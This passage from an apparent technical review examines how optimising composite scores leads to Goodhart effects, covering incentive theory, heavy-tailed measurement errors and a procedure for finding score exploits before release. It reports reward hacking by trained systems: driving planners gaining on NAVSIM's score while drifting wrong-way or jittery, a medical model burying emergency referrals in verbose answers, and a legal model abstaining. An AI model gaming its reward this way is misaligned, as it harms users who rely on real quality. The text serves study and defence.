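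Working on components that take little effort to improve is reasonable when the weights match what users value, because the component with the largest w_i/c_i is then also the best use of a day. Here the weights don't match. The doctors in the earlier example would wait ten seconds to find one more melanoma in every hundred, so saving 16 seconds is worth 1.6 melanomas per hundred to them, while the same work on detection would find 20. If each c_i is constant, a day spent on detection raises the score more than a day spent on speed only when the weight of speed is below 0.3 × 0.5/2 = 0.075.

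The designer of a score may not need a formula more complicated than a weighted sum. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) models people who can either improve themselves or game a decision rule. It proves that if some reasonable rule can direct their effort into real improvement, a linear rule can too. When no set of weights works, the designer probably needs different components.

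### What the score leaves out

A quality that the score omits has a weight of zero, so the formula above assigns it no effort. How much it declines depends on how it interacts with the measured qualities. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem for employees. In its model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays a wage that rises linearly with noisy measurements of some of them. The worker increases effort on each task until the extra pay only just compensates for the extra effort.

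One of their examples is paying teachers by test results when the tests cover basic skills but not creative thinking. If the test is accurate, the best reward per unit of effort on basic skills is

B1 − B2 · (C12/C22)

B1 is the value of one more unit of effort on basic skills, and B2 is the value of one more unit on thinking skills. C12/C22, a ratio of second derivatives of the teacher's cost, is the amount of effort on thinking skills that each extra unit on basic skills displaces. If B1 and B2 are equal, the reward should be half of B1 when each unit displaces half a unit, and negative when each unit displaces more than one. If teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, the ratio is negative and the reward should exceed B1.

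Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage can be best even when some tasks can be measured well, if an unmeasured task is essential and workers can move attention freely between tasks. A fixed wage works only if people will do some work without a bonus. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is to publish a measurement without using it for ranking or training, which protects a quality omitted from the score only if developers have some other reason to care about that quality.

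Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a machine that maximises a proxy covering only some of the attributes a person values, when all the attributes compete for limited resources. In their example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, their squares can add up to at most 100, and the proxy contains only revenue and engagement. Suppose that these two start at 1 and the others at 7, and that each pair moves together:

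| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy was a good choice at the start, when revenue and engagement were scarce. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare attributes by their sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource used. Revenue and engagement have higher sensitivity until all four attributes reach 5, after which diversity and well-being do. Fixed weights that suit today's systems can therefore become wrong as systems improve.

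They prove that if the optimisation settles at one point, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also prove that the person can end up arbitrarily badly off if two further conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, attributes stop at 0, so the final loss is less than 2 points. Most qualities that benchmarks omit also have a minimum, so the first result is usually the relevant one. Neither result applies if the machine leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, because every gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain.

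Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for a system that partly pursues the real goal. Let v_i be the real value of quality i and w_i its weight in the score. The system behaves as if the weight were λ·w_i + (1 − λ)·v_i, where λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the score drives its behaviour. Dividing by v_i gives their distortion index:

D_i = λ · w_i/v_i + (1 − λ)

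The table below uses λ = 0.8 and invented real values, which keep the doctors' rate of exchange between speed and melanomas:

| | Weight in the score | Real value | Distortion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Melanomas found | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| Speed | 0.2 | 0.01 | 16.2 |
| Works on all skin colours | 0 | 0.19 | 0.2 |

Omitted qualities always have the lowest index. Wang and Huang prove that these qualities never get more effort than the ideal allocation would give them, and that the overall result falls short of the ideal. The proof assumes that effort is limited, that the system responds to the score, and that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. It doesn't apply if the score covers every quality. If work on a measured quality also improves an omitted one, the shortfall shrinks. Wang and Huang argue, without proof,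 that it doesn't disappear.

They conclude that reward hacking is inevitable, which is stronger than what they prove. The theorem compares the result with a perfect allocation, and a system can fall short of that while still improving on everything users care about. They also say a higher index means more effort, but this holds only when the real values are equal. Effort follows D_i · v_i, which is 0.16 for speed and 0.34 for melanomas found. The index is more useful for finding mismatches between a score and its purpose than for predicting how much effort each quality will get.

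Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI agents get more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs that an agent could combine badly, and 40 tools form 780. If evaluators add checks only in proportion to the number of tools, they cover a shrinking share of the pairs. But many pairs may hardly matter to users, so checking a small share could still cover most of what users care about.

### Errors with heavy tails

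A score can also fail because its components contain errors. Let measure = goal + error, with the error independent of the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that the effect of strict selection depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. For a goal with an upper limit, there are three main cases:

| Error | How fast large errors become rare | Effect of ever stricter selection |
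|---|---|---|
| Normal | Faster and faster | The goal rises towards its maximum |
| Exponential | By the same factor for each extra point | The goal rises to a plateau |
| Power law | By the same factor for each doubling | The goal rises, then falls back to the average |

If the error in the measure follows a power law, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal among systems that pass a high threshold. A bad system needs a larger error to pass than a good one. Under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error is likely to exceed it, so bad systems that pass tend to pass by a wider margin.

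In a weighted sum, the component with the heaviest tail tends to determine the very top of the ranking. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme.

Suppose that the quality of systems is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the composite is 0.9 times quality plus 0.1 times a speed ratio unrelated to quality. The speed ratio is at least 0.5 and follows a power law: one system in 8 exceeds 1, one in 1,000 exceeds 5 and one in a million exceeds 50. Speed accounts for only 2.7% of the variance of the composite, which has a correlation of 0.99 with quality. For any threshold m above 0.95, the systems that pass have an average quality of m/(2m − 0.9), which gives most of this table:

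| Systems selected | Average quality |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.94 |
| Top 1% | 0.92 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.82 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.69 |
| Top 0.001% | 0.59 |

Average quality is highest when selection stops at about the top 5%. Under stricter selection, quality has little room left to rise, but speed can keep growing. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives a formula for the typical largest value among K draws from a power law. In this example, the formula gives a largest speed ratio of about 0.5 · (K/0.69)^(1/3), or 5.6 among 1,000 systems and 26 among 100,000. Even with a weight of 0.1, a speed ratio of 26 adds 2.6 to the score, nearly three times the most that quality can add.

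Halving the weight of speed only delays the fall in average quality, which reaches the same level once selection is eight times as strict. Capping the speed ratio is more effective. With a cap of 2, the top 0.01% of systems have an average quality above 0.99 instead of 0.69, because many systems reach the cap and are then ranked by quality.

Developers often penalise a model during training for moving away from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this safeguard may not help if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. The model can raise its average reward, with almost no penalty and no change in its true quality, by very rarely producing an output with an enormous error. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), picking the best of n outputs avoids this severe form of the problem for a broad class of rewards.

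These results mostly assume that error and goal are independent, which is doubtful for composite scores, since shortcuts that inflate one component often damage another. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. When goal and error are both normal, each extra point on the measure changes the expected goal by

(Var(goal) + Cov) / (Var(goal) + Var(error) + 2·Cov)

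where Cov is the covariance of goal and error. If the goal varies more than the error, this is always positive. But with variances of 1 for the goal and 4 for the error and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point on the measure means an expected loss of 0.25 on the goal. Light tails are therefore no guarantee.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, so strict selection drives the goal towards zero. At a given threshold, the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter, the reverse of what happens under independence. But fewer systems pass that threshold with a lighter tail, so this compares different degrees of selection. By their formulas, the top 1% of systems would average about a hundredth of the normal goal, however heavy the tail is.

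### When optimisation stays benign

In these models, optimisation does no harm if the score includes the qualities that matter and weights them at roughly their real value, or if the omitted qualities improve along with the measured ones. The score's errors must also be small or light-tailed, and must not be largest where the goal is least met. Limiting the optimisation reduces the risk further. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves for its own model that a very capable optimiser causes disaster with almost any proxy, but that a sufficiently limited one can do some good.

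Experiments suggest that harm from optimising a proxy is common but far from universal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports 30,400 results from randomly generated proxies in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of them, the true reward rose and then fell as the proxy was optimised. In the paper's geometric explanation, the possible behaviours form a many-sided solid, and full optimisation ends at one of its corners. A slightly wrong reward often leads to the same corner as the true one, but if the angle between the two rewards exceeds a critical value, it leads to a different corner. The 19.3% applies only to toy environments and random proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real benchmarks.

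For language models, Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the best of N answers. Across several domains, choosing from more answers seldom reduced correctness, and did so only in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, they showed one reward model the answers without the question. Correctness then peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256.

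Researchers disagree about whether anyone can find the breaking point in advance. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a firm limit on optimisation. Gui and colleagues found useful limits by checking a sample of high-scoring answers against known solutions, but they also prove that no finite sample can rule out a downturn at higher levels of selection. So a designer can locate a breaking point within the range tested but, as Maier and colleagues argue, not beyond it.

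### A search before release

The cheapest test is to score entries that make no attempt at the task. Suppose that 5% of the images in the melanoma test show a melanoma, and that a program which ignores the image gets full marks for speed:

| | Accuracy | Melanomas found | Speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no melanoma" | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.675 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 |
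| Always answers "melanoma" | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.525 |
| Program B | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

A program that never finds a melanoma beats program B. One repair is to replace accuracy with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas and the share of harmless spots classified correctly. Any constant answer then gets 0.5 for balanced accuracy, and the composite score for always answering "no melanoma" drops to 0.45. But the score for always answering "melanoma" rises to 0.75, well above program A's 0.60 and program B's 0.63, because nothing else in the formula penalises false alarms enough. Designers should therefore rerun trivial entries like these after every repair.

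The trivial entries used to test a score should suit the task. A coding benchmark needs an entry that leaves the code unchanged, and a driving benchmark needs one that stops early, a tactic that worked in CARLA. A chatbot benchmark needs one that refuses every request and another that always gives the longest permitted answer. If any of these beats a serious system, the designer should fix the formula instead of banning the entry, because a real system may drift towards the same behaviour.

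Next, the designer should list the qualities that users care about and mark those the score omits. Following Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the designer should then ask whether easy gains on the measured components would reduce or improve each omitted quality. Even a rough measurement of that quality on a few dozen cases, kept out of the score, can show which.

The same applies to flat regions of the score. Above a gate's threshold or a cap, improving a component further adds nothing, so the score in effect omits that component there. When a component is at its ceiling, as continuity was for every model in StoreBench, all new effort to raise the score goes to the other components.

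The designer can estimate the score gained per unit of effort by making a dozen quick changes to a working system, such as shortening its answers, lowering the image resolution or moving its decision threshold. Dividing each gain by the hours or computing time it took gives a ranked list of likely exploits. Changes that raise the score with almost no effort come first, and for each one the designer should ask whether a user would want it. Wang and Huang propose a similar procedure based on their distortion index, in which a learned reward's weights are read from its gradients, or from its response to small input changes if the gradients are unavailable. They have not yet tested the procedure's predictions, and it can only cover qualities that somebody has listed.

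In the last step, the designer looks for exploits that nobody predicted. The designer generates many candidates, ranks them by the composite, and asks people to judge samples from the top and the middle without seeing the scores. If judged quality falls near the top, the designer should stop selection before that point. Gui and colleagues choose this limit using half of the data and check it on the other half, so that chance results don't determine it. They also recommend plotting, on a logarithmic scale, the share of known bad answers that score above each value. A curve that bends more and more steeply downwards suggests a light tail, a straight line suggests an exponential tail, and a curve that flattens out suggests a heavy tail.

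The number of candidates limits what this search can find. If one candidate in 1,000 contains an exploit, 3,000 random candidates have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance is only 3%. Random sampling is therefore a weak test for a score that developers will optimise hard. Kwa and colleagues also used an algorithm that searches directly for text with a high reward. A designer can do the same or pay people to look for exploits.

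## What happened when systems were optimised for composite scores

Training on a composite score can work. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) used reinforcement learning to raise a linear combination of two automatic caption metrics, SPICE and CIDEr. SPICE measures how well a caption fits the content of the picture, and CIDEr keeps the wording fluent. Human raters strongly preferred the resulting captions to those from the same model trained by the usual method or on the standard caption metrics. *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) later found that CIDEr alone and the combination gave the best results overall, and mostly used CIDEr alone because SPICE was slow to compute.

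The 2016 result is convincing because the raters' opinions were not part of the score. Three studies from 2026 also used measures outside the score to check driving software, medical advice and legal reasoning, and found much more damage.

### The NAVSIM driving score

NAVSIM tests driving software on recorded traffic. The software sees a scene and plans the next four seconds. A simulated controller then steers the car along the plan, while other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. *NAVSIM* (2024) combines the results into the PDM score (PDMS), named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model:

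PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

| Term | Condition or measurement | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC | The car causes no collision | 1, or 0.5 for hitting a static object, or 0 |
| DAC | The car stays on the drivable area | 1 or 0 |
| EP | Progress along the route, relative to the better of the plan and a rule-based reference | 0 to 1 |
| TTC | The car is never about to hit something if it keeps its speed and heading | 1 or 0 |
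| C | Acceleration, jerk and turning stay within fixed limits (comfort) | 1 or 0 |

The score is a weighted average of three terms, multiplied by no at-fault collisions (NC) and drivable area compliance (DAC), so a zero on either of those makes the whole score zero. A car that stands still when it could have moved gets nothing for progress, but with full marks on the other terms it still scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.58.

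NAVSIM calculates the score for each scene and then averages the scores. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against recalculating the overall score from averaged components. For example, the best planner in Li, Liu and colleagues' *FlowR2A* (2026) averages 98.8 for NC, 98.0 for DAC, 90.1 for EP, 96.0 for TTC and 100 for comfort. The formula gives 91.2 from these averages, but the published PDMS is 92.8. A failed gate also sets progress to zero in that scene, so using the averages counts the same failure twice.

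### Wrong-way driving at no cost

NAVSIM also measures whether a car drives in the right direction, but PDMS gives this measurement a weight of zero. To test what that allows, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, took plans that followed the centre of the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing the speed. They kept 42 pairs of original and shifted plans, from 37 difficult scenes, in which both plans passed the gates, made almost the same progress, and had identical TTC and comfort scores.

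The shifted plans drove an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, yet the mean PDMS changed by only 0.000019. When the researchers rescored the same plans with direction as a gate, the wrong-way plans lost 0.797. With direction in the weighted average, they lost 0.278 at a weight of 5 and 0.157 at a weight of 2. (The last figure is puzzling, because a weight of 2 added to the existing 12 could cost at most 2/14, or 0.143.)

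The researchers made these plans by hand, so the test shows what the score would allow but not whether trained planners exploit it. To find out, they compared existing planners before and after optimisation. Most of the earlier versions imitate human drivers. ReCogDrive and NoRD were then trained by reinforcement learning with PDMS as the reward. Qwen-Drive's reward used slightly different weights and added a term for staying close to the human driver's path. TOAD leaves the model unchanged and searches for a plan with a high predicted score.

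| Planner | PDMS | Lane keeping | Driving direction | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
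| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.875 → 0.866 | 0.985 → 0.981 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.849 → 0.840 | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.39 → 0.25 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

PDMS doesn't include lane keeping or heading jitter. Lane keeping is the share of scenes in which the car doesn't stray more than half a metre from the centre line for two seconds. Heading jitter adds up how abruptly the planned path changes its rate of turning, in radians.

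Six of the seven planners got worse at lane keeping as their PDMS rose, although TOAD's PDMS gain is within the margin of error. The losses were mostly small. ReCogDrive-2B had the largest, with lane-keeping failures rising from 14% of scenes to about 20%. But it also stayed on the road more often, so it is hard to say that it drives worse overall.

NoRD, the counterexample, improved on PDMS, lane keeping, direction and jitter, and its plans stayed about as easy for the controller to follow. It started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, which may rule out strange plans, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

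NoRD's average progress score rose by 0.091, although its plans became slower and shorter, because it crashed less often and left the road less often. Either failure sets a scene's progress to zero. The share of scenes in which NoRD passed both gates rose from 81.7% to 92.3%, while progress in those scenes stayed at about 0.85.

### A comfort score that nearly everyone passes

Comfort has a nominal weight of one sixth in the average, but planners failed it in only 410 of 291,504 cases, or 0.14%. The 18 entries listed in *FlowR2A* all have comfort scores between 99.8 and 100, while their PDMS ranges from 80.9 to 92.8. That 0.2-point difference in comfort changes PDMS by about 0.03 points.

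The comfort limits are one reason, because rougher driving doesn't lower the score unless it exceeds a limit. In a set of difficult scenes, two versions of DiffusionDrive and the human drivers averaged only about a third of the limit, even on the measurement where they came closest to it. In a different benchmark, nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised the Plan-R1 planner's average peak jerk along the road from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³, with almost no change in its comfort score. Passengers might not mind the increase, since NAVSIM's limit for this kind of jerk is 4.13 m/s³.

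The other reason is that NAVSIM measures comfort after the controller has smoothed the plan. For ReCogDrive-2B, reinforcement learning raised the average peak acceleration in the plans from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but in the simulated drives it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Zhu and colleagues smoothed the positions in the newer DiffusionDrive's plans, which removed at least 70% of the heading jitter but changed the mean PDMS by less than 0.01.

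They also replaced the pass-or-fail comfort score with three continuous ones. On these, the newer DiffusionDrive kept between 65% and 98% of its lead over the older version. A finer scale alone would therefore have changed little, because the scores still measure motion after the controller has acted.

A jittery plan is not obviously a fault if the car drives smoothly. Zhu and colleagues accept that a controller which makes rough plans drivable is not a failure of the benchmark. But the plans matter more if the score gains depend on that controller.

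### Gains that reversed

To test this, Zhu and colleagues let the planners make a new plan every half second for four seconds, in 288 scenes where an earlier planner had tended to fail. In one condition, the usual controller steered the car. In the other, called playback, the car moved exactly as planned. Each planner's first plan was the same in both conditions.

| Planner | PDMS with the controller | PDMS with playback |
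|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

Optimisation improved all five planners with the controller but made three of them much worse with playback. Reinforcement learning increased the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 26 to 111 under playback, but reduced it from 66 to 27 with the controller.

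The problem seems to build up as the model replans. When Qwen-Drive had to stick to its first plan, switching from the controller to playback changed its score by only 0.005. In an earlier set of playback runs, after reinforcement learning, 83% of its plans predicted that the car would slow down, but the next plan usually started again at a higher speed. In one scene, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and left the road.

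The reversal shows that the optimised planners' gains depend on the particular combination of planner and controller, which can't be seen from PDMS alone. A developer who wants to use a different controller would have to test the new combination. The reversal doesn't show that the optimised planners would drive worse on a real road, because playback is the less realistic condition, since a real car never follows a plan exactly. With the controller, ReCogDrive-2B's direction score in these scenes rose from 0.93 to 0.99.

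### What version 2 changed

NAVSIM's second version uses an extended score, EPDMS. *DriveWLA* (2026) gives the formula as

EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

Driving in the correct direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TLC) are now gates. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), DDC is 1 if the car travels less than 2 metres in an oncoming lane within one second, 0.5 from 2 to 6 metres, and 0 beyond that, excluding intersections. Lane keeping (LK) is added to the average, and two terms replace the old comfort score. History comfort (HC) also covers the transition from the car's recorded motion to the plan, and extended comfort (EC) measures whether successive plans agree.

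Version 2 also does not penalise a plan for breaking a rule if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. The organisers later corrected this filter, so *DriveFuture* (2026) labels scores from before the correction separately. Readers should check that published EPDMS scores come from the same version before comparing them.

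When Zhu and colleagues rescored the planners' existing plans with EPDMS, ReCogDrive-2B's gain shrank from 0.042 to 0.019 and DiffusionDrive's from 0.029 to 0.003. NoRD kept 0.097 of its 0.108 gain. In the official version 2 test, which also starts the car from altered positions, reinforcement learning made no reliable difference to the overall scores of ReCogDrive or Qwen-Drive, but NoRD's rose from 0.178 to 0.257.

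The new score still lets gains on one metric offset losses on another. On the original scenes of that test, ReCogDrive-2B's extended comfort fell from 0.764 to 0.329. In a scene that passes the gates, a drop of that size lowers the score by about 0.436 × 2/16 = 0.05 points, which better progress or fewer road departures can easily make up for.

These planners had trained on the old score, so their results can't show what training on the new one would do, but TOAD offers a hint. When it searched for a high PDMS on difficult scenes, the direction score of the candidate plan with the highest predicted score fell by 0.03 within one round. A version that included direction in its search objective raised its direction score from 0.9933 to 0.9944 on the original scenes. But the two versions differ in other ways, including their weights.

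### Medical answers that cover more and help less

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies rubric rewards, which developers use when no program can check whether an answer is right. A rubric is a checklist, often with 20 to 30 criteria per question. A language model judges which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total positive weight, with deductions for listed faults. As in any weighted sum, meeting several easy criteria can make up for missing the most important advice.

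The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on medical questions, then measured their coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a test of medical advice. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers did not use in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

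For the smaller model, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text. In blind comparisons without a rubric, two judge models preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided.

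The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how much the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
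| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice lowers the score by about as much as a paraphrase raises it. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops the advice and names one more item scores about 6 points higher.

ProRubric, the proposed remedy, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's full weight if it meets all the criteria in that group, and nothing otherwise. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels the credit if the answer makes a specified mistake, such as delaying urgent care.

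This changes the value of an easy point. Suppose a group contains three criteria with a weight of 1 each, and the model meets two of them independently, each half the time. Always meeting the third then adds 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to the expected reward, compared with 1 under the sum. The gain falls to 0.03 if the model meets each of the other two a tenth of the time, and rises to 2.43 if it meets each nine times in ten. The reward therefore favours finishing a nearly complete group over collecting single points from several groups.

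The controls use the smaller model, with averages over three training runs:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for moving away from the original model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
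| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped, so length alone is not the cause. The penalty restored appropriateness mostly by preventing the model from learning. Changing how the criteria were combined helped without losing coverage, even when their wording stayed the same. But requiring every criterion in a group isn't essential. A single overall grade did just as well, as did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group.

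ProRubric recovers 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost on appropriateness, so its answers are still much less appropriate than the untrained model's. It still adds the groups' scores together, and its answers still average 9,800 characters. When two judge models compared the answers without a rubric, one preferred ProRubric's and the other preferred the untrained model's.

A simpler method, fine-tuning the model on a published set of good answers without reinforcement learning, did better on these medical measures. Its appropriateness was 66.3, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Each answer in the set was the best of six by rubric score, so mild selection on a rubric seems to have done no harm here. But the fine-tuned models did worse on some tests outside their target task, and the larger one lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, a science test.

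The effect also varied by subject. On a separate appropriateness test with the same four criteria in every subject, training on the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. The researchers don't know why the writing scores improved.

A language model assigned all these appropriateness scores. In HealthBench's own test of judges, it agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65). Its agreement was lowest on complex responses (0.45, against 0.57 among physicians). The scores are therefore reliable enough to take a 28-point fall seriously, but not to rank methods one or two points apart.

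### Legal answers without an answer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately bad reward. They rewarded only the number of citations (weight 1.0), the amount of legal jargon (0.7) and the length of the answer (0.3). They measured each feature in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped it at three.

Accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50.0%, which is chance level, to 7.2%. The whole drop is explained by the fall in the share of responses that ended with a usable "yes" or "no", from 90.0% to 10.9%. The trained model was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it answered, compared with 55.6% before training, but that sample is too small to show an improvement.

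The researchers call this strategic abstention and argue that giving no answer is the best response to such a reward, but their proof shows only that abstaining beats policies that sometimes give short answers. The proof assumes that the model can add "yes" or "no" to a long response without changing its surface features, so a long response with an answer gets the same reward as one without.

A limit on output length explains the result better. The model could write at most 256 tokens and was prompted to give its answer at the end. During training, the average response grew from 136 tokens to about 250, so many responses were probably cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from a learned reluctance to answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help settle the question.

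Length had the smallest weight in the reward. One standard deviation was about 67 words, so the average increase of 86 words added only about 0.3 × 86/67 = 0.39 points, well under half of the total gain. But the extra length did the most damage, because it used up space that the answer needed.

Sahoo and Shenk also tested four diagnostics:

| Diagnostic | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
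| Goodhart Divergence Metric | Correlation between the reward and correctness over recent responses | −0.020 at the end |
| Regret Gap | Gain in the reward minus a scaled gain in correctness | 1.097 at the end |
| Confidence Theater Score | How much a response looks like a lawyer's work | Rose from 0.836 to 0.982 |
| Citation Plausibility Rate | Whether citations have a plausible form | All 12 case names found after training passed |

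The first two detected that the reward was unrelated to correctness, but that was already true at the start. They were poor at detecting the collapse itself because their measure of correctness gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The untrained model averages 0.500 − 0.400 = 0.10 on this measure, and the trained one averages 0.072 − 0.037 = 0.035. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, but the measure hardly changed, because a model that guesses scores about the same as one that doesn't answer. The Regret Gap therefore mostly tracks the rise in the reward.

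The Confidence Theater Score depends almost entirely on response length, which the reward was already increasing, so it soon reached its ceiling. The citation check accepts any case name in which both parties have at least three letters, whether or not the case exists. Counting the responses with a usable answer would have been simpler and more informative than any of the four measures. Testing accuracy early would also have revealed the problem, since accuracy on a set of 84 questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333 between steps 15 and 45 of 476.

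This result comes from one training run with one set of weights. Sahoo and Shenk suggest asking for the answer first, limiting the length reward to what fits in the output, penalising missing answers, and rewarding correctness. A small weight on correctness may not be enough. A bare "yes" scores about −1.1 on the original reward, while responses late in training average about 1.0, so a correct short answer would need a bonus of more than 2 to match them.

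### Which failures came from the weights

One way to tell whether the weights caused a failure is to check whether different positive weights on the same components would have prevented it. For PDMS, they mostly would not have. The formula omits direction and lane keeping, and comfort would separate few planners at any weight because nearly all of them pass. Version 2, however, includes extended comfort, and its value does change, so a higher weight would have made its fall lower the total score more.

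In the rubric study, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness ended at 25.3, compared with 26.0 under the original weights. The researchers tried only one new set of weights, but the change was large. If all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have risen from 13.5% of the total to about 38%.

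They blame the weighted sum, but their results suggest that a missing criterion matters about as much. The original rubric had no criterion for staying on the question and leaving out unnecessary material. Adding one raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, almost the same as the 34.9 from grouping the original criteria. Adding it to ProRubric gave 43.1. The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. That is a fair reason to keep it out of the comparison, but a designer who knows what physicians want should put it in the rubric.

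A faulty judge may also have contributed. On the physicians' criteria, a model from the same family as the training judge passed many answers that the stricter evaluation judge failed. These disagreements made up 27.5% of its verdicts on the untrained model's answers and about 45% after training on the weighted sum. The trained model may have learned to write answers that this family of judges overrates. Training against a judge from another family would test this, but every rubric reward in the study came from the same one.

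In the legal study, the reward did not measure correctness or whether the response contained an answer, so no choice of positive weights could have taught the model to reason better. Setting the length weight to zero might still have prevented the collapse by leaving room for the answer.

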